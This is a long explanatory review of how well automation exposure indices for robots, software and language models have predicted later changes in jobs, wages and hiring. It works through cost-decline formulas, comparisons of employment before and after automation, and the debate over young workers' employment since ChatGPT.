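Packing is one of the jobs in which robots can compete with people on cost, and they can do 97% of its tasks. Robots also weld well, but they can't compete on cost for a welder's whole job, which includes moving large parts into place, climbing ladders and inspecting the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing people, according to 최. A robot that does half of a job often still needs a person next to it, so the cost of automating some tasks depends on whether robots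 can do the others.

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. Anthropic estimates that costs must fall about 70% before robots are cheaper than people for 10% of work, and that this would take about 40 years at the past rate. The arithmetic is that of compound decline. If costs fall by a fraction $r$ each year, the time until they have fallen by a fraction $d$ is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1-d)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

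If costs fall 3% a year ($r = 0.03$), a 70% fall ($d = 0.7$) takes $T = 39.5$ years. The cost of robotic welding must fall 80% to match the cost of a person, which would take 53 years at the same rate.

As prices fall, the competitive share would rise slowly at first, then faster. A 20% price fall raises it only from 0.3% to 0.8%, while a 70% fall raises it to 10%. Robots could therefore stay too expensive for years, and then many tasks could become worth automating within a short period.

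The 40-year figure depends heavily on its assumptions, including that wages and job content stay fixed. If wages rose 1% a year while robots became 3% cheaper, the same gap would close in about 30 years. In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times faster than in the past, and robots become cheaper for 10% of work around 2040. For costs alone to fall 70% in 14 years, they would have to drop about 8% a year.

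Cost per unit of work can also fall while the price of a robot stays the same, if the robot works faster or needs less supervision. Better AI could plausibly bring such gains, so the past rate may be too pessimistic a guide. But forecasts about robots have often been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected a robot in every household by 2020.

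Besides price, Anthropic names robots' limited abilities, regulation and people's preferences as barriers. A passenger may refuse a driverless taxi even if it costs less than one with a driver, and a city may ban driverless taxis.

### Fifty years of robot exposure

Anthropic compared its exposure scores with changes in wages and employment since 1977. Both fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This would be expected if robots displaced workers, but the comparison can't establish that they did, because many exposed jobs are in factories, and factory workers also lost work to imports and ordinary machinery over the same period.

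Robots' abilities grew slowly over those decades. Each year, they became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. If the pace was steady, robots could already do around 30% of physical work in 1977, compared with 74% today. The definition covers many simple automatic machines and counts work that they can do only in specially built spaces, which helps explain why the 1977 estimate is high even though few workplaces had robots then. At the same pace, the 26% that robots still can't do would halve in about 34 years.

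The estimate that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of work seems to conflict with these findings that robots have reduced employment for half a century. Part of the explanation is probably that the estimate covers only work that people still do. Once a robot can do a task more cheaply than a person, employers tend to switch, and the task eventually disappears from job descriptions. A survey of today's tasks will then find few that robots do more cheaply, however many they have already taken over. The 0.3% therefore measures how much automation is ready to happen now, not how much robots have changed work so far.

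### Cameras and image generators

A camera that inspects products doesn't need to move, so a robot index may miss it. Vision is one of ROE's 16 capabilities, and leaving it out moves the average occupation by only 1.2 percentile points. The shift is small because many of the other capabilities relate to the same abilities, so it doesn't mean that computer vision matters little for work.

Scoring each AI application separately solves this problem. Felten and colleagues' image-generation version of AIOE, which ranks interior designers highest, is based only on how closely image generation relates to each ability. Engberg and co-authors also score AI subfields separately and track them over time.

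Sartor and colleagues compared the language-modelling and image-generation versions of AIOE with ROE on pay, education and creative ability. AIOE rises with pay and education, while ROE falls. Image generation uses a different architecture from language modelling, but its outputs also appear on a screen, and the abilities it relates to are far from those of a logger or a truck driver. Adding it to a language-model index broadens the index but does not correct the low scores for physical work.

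Image recognition is a harder case because whether it is worth using often depends on its cost. *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues that Sartor and colleagues cite, found that only a minority of the vision tasks exposed to AI would be cost-effective to automate at the time. AI systems have become cheaper since, so that minority may now be larger.

A simple condition shows why an exposed vision task may not be worth automating. If a task takes a share $\tau$ of a worker's time, the worker costs $W$ a year, and $n$ workers share one system that costs $C$ a year, the system pays for itself only when

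$$\tau\, W\, n > C$$

The invented pharmacy technician spends 10% of the day checking pills by eye. If a technician costs $50,000 a year, those checks cost $5,000. A camera system that costs $20,000 a year, including installation and someone to look into its mistakes, would save money only if it took over the checks of more than four technicians. A hospital pharmacy with ten technicians would buy it but a corner shop with two would not, even though the task is equally exposed in both. The calculation would change if a software company sold the same system to thousands of small pharmacies and spread its costs among them.

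### The same job on three measures

ROE, Anthropic's robot levels and Anthropic's cost estimates can give very different answers for one job:

| Job | Relatedness (ROE) | What robots can do today | Cost compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packers | High (job family averages about 1) | 97% of the tasks | Competitive |
| Welders | High (job family averages about 1) | Weld, but not all the surrounding work | About five times as high |
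| Dentists | High | Almost nothing | No capable robot to price |

The two robot indices are fairly similar across all 774 occupations, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Much of this similarity probably comes from the difference between physical and mental work, which both indices would reflect even if their finer distinctions were wrong. Some of the largest gaps are for dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists. Their ROE scores are high because their work needs steady hands and the ROE prompt assumes that a robot already has the necessary skill. Anthropic's raters looked for a robot that has been shown to do the work and found almost none.

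Both scores are reasonable. A dental student who will practise until 2070 has some reason to care about the high ROE, since robots may acquire fine dexterity by then. A health ministry deciding how many dentists to train this year should rely on the score near zero. For packers, the three measures agree, so people in a warehouse town have reason to expect automation soon.

Bank tellers and casino cashiers, by contrast, score higher on Anthropic's index than on ROE. A likely reason is that machines can count and dispense cash without anything like a teller's abilities. ROE compares a robot's capabilities with a person's, so it will tend to miss tasks that engineers have redesigned to suit a machine.

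The same may be true of counting and packing tablets. Pharmacies already use machines that do this without fingers, so the task is at robot level 1 or above.

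## Did the early indices predict what was automated?

Economists have compared several of the measures built between 2003 and 2021 with what later happened to jobs, pay and hiring. The robot indices of 2026 are too new to check this way.

### What counts as a successful prediction

An index can be right or wrong about rank order, size, timing and cause. Its rank order is right if high-scoring jobs changed more than low-scoring ones. Size and timing are how much work machines took over and by when. Cause is the hardest to check because a new law, a recession or cheap imports can shrink the same jobs that automation would.

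Most checks use employment, since governments count workers every year and nobody counts automated tasks. But employment can rise in an automated job and fall in an untouched one. Suppose machines could take over a share $E$ of an occupation's work, employers hand over a share $A$ of that, and demand for what the occupation produces grows by $g$. The number of workers then changes from $L_0$ to $L_1$ according to

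$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (1 - E A)(1 + g)$$

If the workforce grows by 28%, demand may have grown by 28% with no automation, or by 60% while a fifth of the work was automated, since 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. Automation can cause part of that growth in demand, because lower costs can lead to lower prices and more sales.

The number of American freight and stock labourers rose by 27.5% between 2008 and 2018, while warehouses were buying robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had forecast a 0.8% fall for the decade. Handel's 2022 review for the Bureau suggests that online shopping may explain the growth.

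An index also has to predict better than simpler methods, such as ranking jobs by pay or extending past trends. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) built measures of workers' exposure to technology that span almost two centuries. They found that technology in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. An index that just gave high scores to low-paid jobs would therefore have ranked occupations fairly well in many decades, whatever it assumed about machines. According to Anthropic, the US government's forecasts for occupations have pointed in the right direction but added little to a straight-line extension of earlier growth.

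### Frey and Osborne against later employment

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They also wrote that machines were likely to replace the highest-scoring occupations relatively soon, a claim that later data can test.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) applied an easy test, checking only whether the predicted probabilities of automation had any relation to employment growth across 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest. If the two groups had the same underlying growth rate, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

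The full probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label. A probability of 1 rather than 0 went with 6.6 percentage points less growth, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth. When Coelli and Borland added the older division of jobs into routine or nonroutine and manual or cognitive, the effect of the probabilities shrank to 2.7 points and became indistinguishable from zero. The probabilities overlap heavily with that older division. Frey and Osborne put 81% of workers in routine cognitive jobs at high risk, compared with 12% in nonroutine cognitive jobs.

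Coelli and Borland also found faults in the scores. The experts had labelled accountants as fully automatable, although O\*NET's task list for accountants includes interviewing workers and advising managers. Frey and Osborne had named manual dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, but jobs that need more of it received higher automation probabilities on average.

Later employment fits the bottleneck argument somewhat better than it fits the scores. Occupations in the lowest third for dexterity and cramped working positions grew about 6 points less than those in the middle third, as the argument implies. The support is partial, because occupations in the highest third grew no faster than those in the middle.

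The probabilities don't indicate timing either. They cluster near 0 and near 1, which Frey and Osborne interpreted as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the clusters are an artefact, because the experts labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable, and a logistic model trained on a nearly even split of zeros and ones tends to push its predictions toward the two ends. The headline share of workers at high risk also depends heavily on the cutoff. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 puts 64% of workers at high risk, and raising it to 0.9 puts 31% there.

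### The OECD's follow-up

In 2018 the OECD estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation, using the same survey as Arntz and colleagues. Georgieff and Milanez checked this estimate against employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half, according to the OECD's summary of their results, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021).

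The OECD calls its estimates good predictors of employment growth, which is fair as far as rank order goes, but it published them when most of the test period was already over. The riskier half also employed 74% of workers with little education, compared with 13% of the highly educated. The share of people with little education in the working-age population fell by 4 points on average, so some of the 12-point gap would probably have appeared without any new machines.

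The risk ratings fit individual occupations less well than they fit the averages. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with 50% of their jobs in the high-risk group, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Employment did fall among clerical support workers, printers and metalworkers, all of whom the OECD had rated as at risk.

Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. There were signs that their productivity grew faster, which the OECD takes as a hint that automation can create demand as well as remove work. Workers in higher-risk occupations lost some job security. For every 10 points of extra risk, the time people had spent with their employer, adjusted for age, fell by the equivalent of about a month over the seven years.

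### Telemarketers, drivers and other named jobs

Handel reviewed 28 occupations that well-known books and papers had cited as examples of jobs at risk. Earlier computers had hardly affected ten of them, including truck drivers, cleaners and translators. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, about twice the rate for all jobs. It grew by 2.7% in a second group that older software had already changed, such as cashiers and telemarketers.

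Four jobs with high early scores show how little a score says about what follows:

| Occupation | Early score | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% chance of automation (Frey and Osborne) | 342,000 in 2008, 168,000 in 2018 |
| Heavy truck drivers | High risk (Frey and Osborne) | 1.7 million in 2012, over 2.2 million in 2023 |
| Forklift drivers | Top of the robot ranking (Webb) | 610,000 in 2008, 615,000 in 2018 |
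| Personal care aides | High risk (Frey and Osborne) | 1.1 million in 2013, over 2 million in 2018 |

Frey and Osborne put telemarketers at the top of their 2013 list, and half the jobs went within a decade. They got the rank, the direction and roughly the size of the change right, but probably for the wrong reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes most of the fall to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls. The number of telemarketers had also fallen by 37% between 1999 and 2009, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a decline too.

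Truck drivers show the opposite pattern. In 2020 the BLS projected about 2.06 million heavy truck drivers for 2029, and the occupation had passed that number by 2023. In the 2010s, its economists had decided not to lower their job forecasts to account for driverless vehicles, because they expected regulation and public safety concerns to slow adoption. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) reports that driverless trucking still had no meaningful effect on jobs.

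Automation has gone further with taxis. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, and Anthropic's robot study rated taxi drivers among the workers most exposed to existing machines. Frey and Osborne's 89% for taxi drivers now looks like a reasonable judgment of what a machine could do. But if "relatively soon" meant the 2010s, it was much too early as a prediction of when drivers would lose their work.

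The agency did once correctly forecast that a new technology would reduce employment in an occupation. In the early 2000s it saw that digital cameras were about to replace film and projected that jobs for photographic process workers, who develop film, would fall by 24% between 2004 and 2014. They fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, and only 9,200 were left in 2023. The forecast was right about the direction, cause and approximate date of the decline but greatly underestimated its size. It also relied on knowing that customers were already buying a particular product, and no general index contains that information.

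### The routine-task index

The routine-task index has the longest record of the early measures. Autor and Dorn built it to explain job polarization, the growth of low-paid and high-paid work at the expense of the middle. They found that American regions that started with more routine jobs adopted computers faster, and that less-educated workers there moved into low-paid services such as cleaning and food preparation. The job ratings behind the index date from the 1970s, before most of these changes, but Autor and Dorn chose the formula afterward, so their result shows that the index fits past changes well, not that it forecast them.

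Coelli and Borland's test comes closer to a forecast because it uses employment data from after the index was built. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 1% in routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical and sales work, and by 11% to 12% in the other three groups. When one model included both the index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the index did better, though neither coefficient was clearly different from zero. By itself, the index had a significant negative relation to growth and explained about 5% of the variation. From 2010 to 2018 this relation was not significant, although routine cognitive jobs still grew slowly.

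Routine manual jobs should also have shrunk, but they grew by about 11%. One reason may be that Coelli and Borland classed bus, taxi and delivery drivers as routine manual workers, while Autor and Dorn's index gives bus drivers the lowest score of all. Factories were also still recovering from the recession of 2008 and 2009.

Over a longer period, the losses fit the routine account well. Among US occupations that shrank by a large percentage between 1999 and 2018, Handel lists the 30 that lost the most jobs. By their official codes, 24 are office-support or production occupations, the two kinds of work that Autor and Dorn describe as routine. Word processors and typists lost 80% of their jobs, sewing machine operators 66%, and telephone operators 90%.

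This is the best evidence that any early measure predicted displacement, but trade and offshoring also caused some of the job losses, especially in clothing. Most of the technology involved was also old. Typists were still losing work to the personal computers of the 1980s, and dressmaking had been shrinking for decades. An index published in 2005 or 2010 that covered only new technology would have missed many of these losses.

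Large losses were also rare. Occupations that shrank by more than 45% over those 19 years lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999, while the total number of jobs grew by more than 19 million.

### Robots and software

Before applying his method to AI, Webb checked the patent scores for robots and software against American employment and pay between 1980 and 2010. He compared jobs at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure within the same industry. The more exposed job lost roughly a tenth to a fifth of its employment share for robots, and about a tenth for software. Pay also fell, by more for robots than for software.

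These effects are large, and the patent method is the only early measure that includes a historical test. But the test covers only the past and measures average effects. Forklift driver, the occupation with the highest robot score, had about as many workers in 2018 as in 2008.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured the effect of robots that employers had actually installed. They compared commuting zones, which are areas within which people live and work, according to how much robot adoption their industries would bring them. In simplified form, the exposure of area $z$ is

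$$X_z = \sum_i \ell_{zi}\, R_i$$

where $\ell_{zi}$ is the share of the area's workers in industry $i$ and $R_i$ is the number of robots per thousand workers that advances in robotics added to that industry. If a fifth of a town's workers build cars, the car industry adds ten robots per thousand workers and the town's other industries add none, the town's exposure is two robots per thousand.

*Robots and Jobs* reports that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of adults have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to roughly 1,670 adults, so the drop is a little over three jobs per robot. The areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had not been on a different path from other areas before then, which makes it less likely that an existing decline explains the losses.

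Robots eliminated about 400,000 American jobs, according to MIT Sloan, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the total in 2019. The losses were concentrated in places with particular factories and were far too small to support a forecast that nearly half of all jobs were at high risk.

Anthropic notes that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions about their effect on employment. The OECD found that countries that added more robots between 2012 and 2019 did not have slower employment growth. Comparing areas within a country can show local job losses that comparing countries hides, if robots make cars cheaper and the extra sales create jobs elsewhere in the country. For the same reason, comparing areas can exaggerate the national loss.

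### AI before ChatGPT

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo compared the early AI scores of Felten, Brynjolfsson and Webb with nearly all online American job adverts from 2010 onward. They scored each workplace by how closely its workers' tasks matched what AI could do at the time, and looked at what the workplace advertised for afterwards.

Adverts for people with AI skills grew rapidly between 2010 and 2018, and exposed workplaces drove the growth. The same workplaces cut hiring for other positions, and the published version of the study adds that they changed the skills they required for the positions that remained. The indices succeeded on rank order, but the outcome was adoption and hiring at a workplace, which is easier to predict than what happens to an occupation.

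The success does not extend to whole occupations or industries, where the working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* found no discernible relation between AI exposure and the growth of employment or wages. The paper's explanation is that AI was replacing people in some tasks without yet changing the totals. The same result would also appear if the workplaces that cut hiring had lost business to competitors that were expanding.

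Machine translation, the clearest case of language technology from that period, improved greatly in the 2010s and was one of the ten applications in AIOE. Yet the number of American interpreters and translators rose by 49% between 2008 and 2018, more than twice the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. Globalization was adding more translation work than the software removed.

AIOE best predicted where people would later use language models. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, it explained more than half of the variation in generative AI use between occupations, far more than Webb's AI score or suitability for machine learning did. Frey and Osborne's list would probably predict this use poorly, since it rates writers and lawyers as very unlikely to be automated.

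AIOE succeeded with chatbots, though Felten and colleagues did not foresee them. It succeeded because their survey respondents linked every kind of AI mainly to mental abilities, and language models turned out to be useful mainly for mental work. Ranking jobs by cognitive ability would probably have worked nearly as well. AIOE's record with chatbots is therefore not evidence that it would anticipate the use of robots or cameras.

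### The offshoring forecast

In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that employers could move roughly a quarter of American jobs abroad. His approach resembles an exposure index. He judged from descriptions of each occupation whether someone far away could do the work and deliver the result, often electronically. Like the language-model indices, this method tends to rate desk jobs as more vulnerable.

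Adam Ozimek revisited the forecast ten years later in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*. According to Anthropic's summary, most of the jobs considered vulnerable had maintained healthy employment growth. Anthropic cites this as a reason for humility about its own measure.

The totals combine jobs with opposite outcomes. Offshoring of customer service increased markedly, according to Handel, yet the number of American customer service representatives grew 32% between 2008 and 2018. The number of computer programmers fell 41% over the same decade, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in that occupation mostly to offshoring. Both jobs were easy to move offshore, so a feasibility score alone could not have distinguished them.

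Slow technology is a weak explanation here, because telephone lines, internet connections and lower foreign wages were all in place when Blinder wrote. Companies could have moved far more jobs abroad than they did. They presumably had reasons not to, such as quality, language, trust or the cost of managing people at a distance. Similar reasons could keep people in AI-exposed jobs indefinitely.

### A wrong index or a slow rollout?

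When employers have not adopted a technology, $A$ in the earlier formula is close to zero, and $E$ cannot be inferred from the number of workers. An index that scored an occupation at 0.9 and one that scored it at 0.1 then predict the same employment. Researchers can use employment data to test an index only after adoption, or with a separate measure of the extent of adoption.

Ordinary software meets that condition, since offices have used it for decades. The routine-task index ranked clerical work correctly, though the job losses took much longer than the arrival of the technology would suggest. The index did less well on manual work, where the effects of machines are hard to separate from those of imports and the recovery from recession.

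Researchers have counts of installed industrial robots, so they can separate the robots' effect from slow adoption. Robots displaced workers in the places where companies installed them, and Webb's scores identify the right kinds of job on average. The national effect was small because companies installed few robots. It is unclear whether a high score is wrong for a job that robots hardly do, such as a builder's, or whether robots will do more of that job later.

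Employment data are least useful for judging predictions about driverless vehicles. The number of truck drivers grew by about 30% in 11 years, which would refute a forecast of imminent job loss but is not evidence against the claim that a computer could drive the truck. Frey and Osborne allowed "perhaps a decade or two" from 2013, so their forecast period runs to 2033. A better test would compare drivers' work in cities where driverless taxis operate at scale with drivers' work in similar cities that have none.

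In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought the outlook for radiologists over the next five to ten years was quite negative, but the specialty still existed when that decade ended in 2026. Between 2000 and 2019, the number of American radiologists whose main activity was patient care rose from 28,444 to 37,068. Their share of all physicians in patient care fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.26% in 2019, though it is unclear whether software contributed. Many papers found that AI matched radiologists at reading images, but it was a mistake to treat reading images as the whole job, because radiologists also do a wide variety of other diagnostic work. An index that scored tasks separately, including image recognition, would have avoided that mistake, but it still could not have predicted when hospitals would buy the software.

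## Do language-model scores predict job losses?

Economists have had a decade or more to compare the older indices with employment, but the record for language-model scores starts only with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, employment of young workers in high-scoring jobs has fallen well behind employment of young workers in other jobs. It is much less clear that AI caused this, because the same jobs went through several other shocks in 2022.

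### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

Most studies use a design that economists call difference-in-differences. They sort occupations by an exposure score and compare how an outcome changed in the high-scoring group ($H$) and the low-scoring group ($L$):

$$\hat\delta = (Y_{H,\text{after}} - Y_{H,\text{before}}) - (Y_{L,\text{after}} - Y_{L,\text{before}})$$

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a typical example, treats the top quarter of workers' occupations on AIOE as the exposed group, the bottom quarter as the control group, and ChatGPT's release as the start of the effect. AIOE dates from 2021, so nobody can have adjusted it to fit later events.

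The estimate equals AI's effect only under strong assumptions. The main one, "parallel trends", is that the exposed and control groups would have changed by the same amount without generative AI. AI must also not affect the control group. If a graduate who can't find an office job goes to work in a restaurant, the exposed group loses a worker and the control group gains one, so the gap between them overstates the loss.

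Parallel trends is a strong assumption when the groups being compared differ so much. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. Just before ChatGPT's release, the exposed group earned 47% more and was almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

Scope bias can also make comparisons based on language-model scores understate the effect of AI as a whole. Frank, Ahn and Moro's *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025) used states' unemployment insurance records for 2010 to 2020 and found that only a combination of exposure scores predicted unemployment risk. If several technologies affect unemployment at once, sorting workers by a language-model score puts packers and drivers, whom other machines may displace, into the supposedly unaffected control group.

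Researchers can partly check parallel trends with an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups in each month or quarter. According to *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Federal Reserve, a real AI effect should leave the gap near zero until ChatGPT's release, after which the gap should open and last.

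### Young workers on the payroll

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) started much of the debate. It used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and sorted occupations into fifths, mainly by the Eloundou scores that GPT-4 assigned. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell 16% relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and September 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

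The 16% comes from a model that compares jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm equally. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with data to June 2026, leads with a simpler comparison. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). The same calculation gave 15% for July 2025, so the gap has widened, but the 16% and 19% figures also come from different methods.

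Nearly half of the 19% gap for young workers comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of their jobs in exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The young workers' gap comes from reduced hiring, since separations fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the others. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

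One finding suggests more directly that AI contributed to job losses. When the economists sorted occupations by how people use Claude, young workers' employment fell most where users hand over whole tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure lost about 10% more young workers, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Use that keeps a person involved had no clear relation to young workers' employment. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce this split, but offshoring might, because work that people can hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad.

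### How well the result survives checks

The 2026 revision compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths, then adds controls for other traits of the occupations:

| Control added | Gap in growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
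| All three | −8.0 |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Controlling for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether the researchers should do so. Graduates may be losing work because language models do best at what colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. Or the market for young graduates may have weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, in which case the gap without the control is too big. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

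The choice of index makes little difference. The economists repeated the analysis with five other measures, including AIOE and the 2018 index of suitability for machine learning, and each time employment of young workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth. They take this as evidence that the result is robust, but it may also be a reason for doubt. The survey by Bick and colleagues showed that suitability for machine learning is barely related to where workers use generative AI. If the same decline appears with that index, it may reflect something that all the scores share.

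The payroll sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country does. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only −2.2 points for 2022 to 2024 (95% interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with −13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. A change in the survey's population weights explains some of the difference. Still, the 19% figure applies to ADP's clients, and the national figure is probably smaller.

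The within-firm estimates have become less secure. Replying to critics in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that with firm-level controls the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors at least partly caused the earlier fall. Their *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that with improved data these estimates still point the same way but depend more on how the model is set up.

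### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that studies should not be built around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups is claiming benefits in a given month. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups like construction. The gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment risk in the exposed groups levelled off instead of rising faster.

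They then let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which began to rise in March 2022. Without this term, ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large and highly significant effect, but once the term was included, exposure after the release explained almost nothing more. This shows how easily the standard design can mislead. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because there is only one national rate, and it rose and stayed high over much the same months in which chatbots spread.

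Unemployment claims also miss the people the payroll study is about, since a 22-year-old who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits. So Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward moved into highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and for the classes of 2021 and 2022 the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs in general, and neither shortfall changed much when ChatGPT was released.

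Job adverts show similar timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but the New York Fed economists also found that adverts for exposed jobs began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release. The economists found that the gap stopped growing after 2023, and that adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly together. Both of these results are hard to reconcile with AI steadily replacing beginners.

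Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a blow aimed at the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, hires nobody for a year and dismisses nobody. A group that spans $n$ years of age at the bottom of the range loses

$$\frac{1}{n}$$

of its members in that year, because the oldest move up and nobody replaces them at the youngest age. For ages 22 to 25, $n$ is 4 and the loss is 25%, while every older group keeps its size because younger workers age into it. A freeze that hits exposed occupations harder would therefore produce much of the payroll pattern by itself.

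Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree. In those groups, exposed and unexposed jobs depend on new hires more similarly, so a hiring freeze should affect both kinds of job more equally. This weakens the ageing explanation but doesn't rule it out.

They also concede that the trends differed before ChatGPT. Measured against 2018 and 2019, exposed jobs for young workers gained about 13 points relative to unexposed ones by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The pandemic gains were gone by November 2022, so most of the decline since then has been below the 2018–2019 level. A correction after a hiring boom should have stopped at that level, but the decline has continued for more than three years. This is the best argument that something lasting has happened to these jobs, though it doesn't show that AI caused it.

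### What else the scores can pick up

Rankings by exposure come close to rankings by cognitive or remote work, as earlier sections showed. So anything that hits office jobs after 2022 will appear as an effect of exposure. If shock $k$ has size $\lambda_k$, and the two groups have sensitivities $s_{H,k}$ and $s_{L,k}$ to it, the estimate approaches

$$\delta + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(s_{H,k} - s_{L,k})$$

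According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. If AI had no effect but a slump cut employment by 8% in those sectors and nowhere else, employment in the most exposed fifth would fall about 3 points behind the least exposed fifth. For such a slump alone to produce the 18-point gap among young workers, their employment in those sectors would have to fall by half, assuming they are spread across sectors like other workers. A slump could therefore explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

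The two sides cite the same research by Zens and co-authors but disagree about whether interest rates hit exposed jobs harder. Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on its finding that easily automated work suffers more when rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its occupation scores and found that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to rates, since construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. But those scores are based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture industries that make goods. They may miss how the 2022 increases affected technology firms that depended on low rates, so the nearly unchanged gap in the table is weaker evidence against an interest-rate explanation than it looks.

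Technology firms had other problems too. Job adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 after a pandemic hiring spree. From the 2022 tax year, American firms had to deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. Yet the gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

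Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that the AI effect on junior hiring shrank sharply once they accounted for remote work, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data, the AI effect remained. Lambert and Schindler identify junior workers by a data company's seniority labels, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

Offshoring is a related concern, since jobs that people can do from home can often be done from another country. The payroll data offer a test, because bank tellers, office clerks and receptionists have high exposure scores but mostly can't work remotely. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs of this kind. However, receptionists used generative AI far less than their scores predict, so it would be surprising if chatbots had caused most of the slowdown there.

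### Unemployment on five measures

Surveys of workers show much less disruption than the payroll records do. *AI and Jobs*, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, uses AIOE and the government's monthly household survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations.

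Eckhardt and Goldschlag then repeated the tests with four other measures: the Eloundou scores by human raters, the Eloundou scores by GPT-4, a similar index rated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Webb's patent score. Unemployment rose faster for exposed workers only under the two measures rated by a language model, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. The human and GPT-4 versions of the Eloundou scores use the same rubric, so changing the rater alone changed whether a difference appeared. Eckhardt and Goldschlag stress that the differences are small, and that even a large one wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

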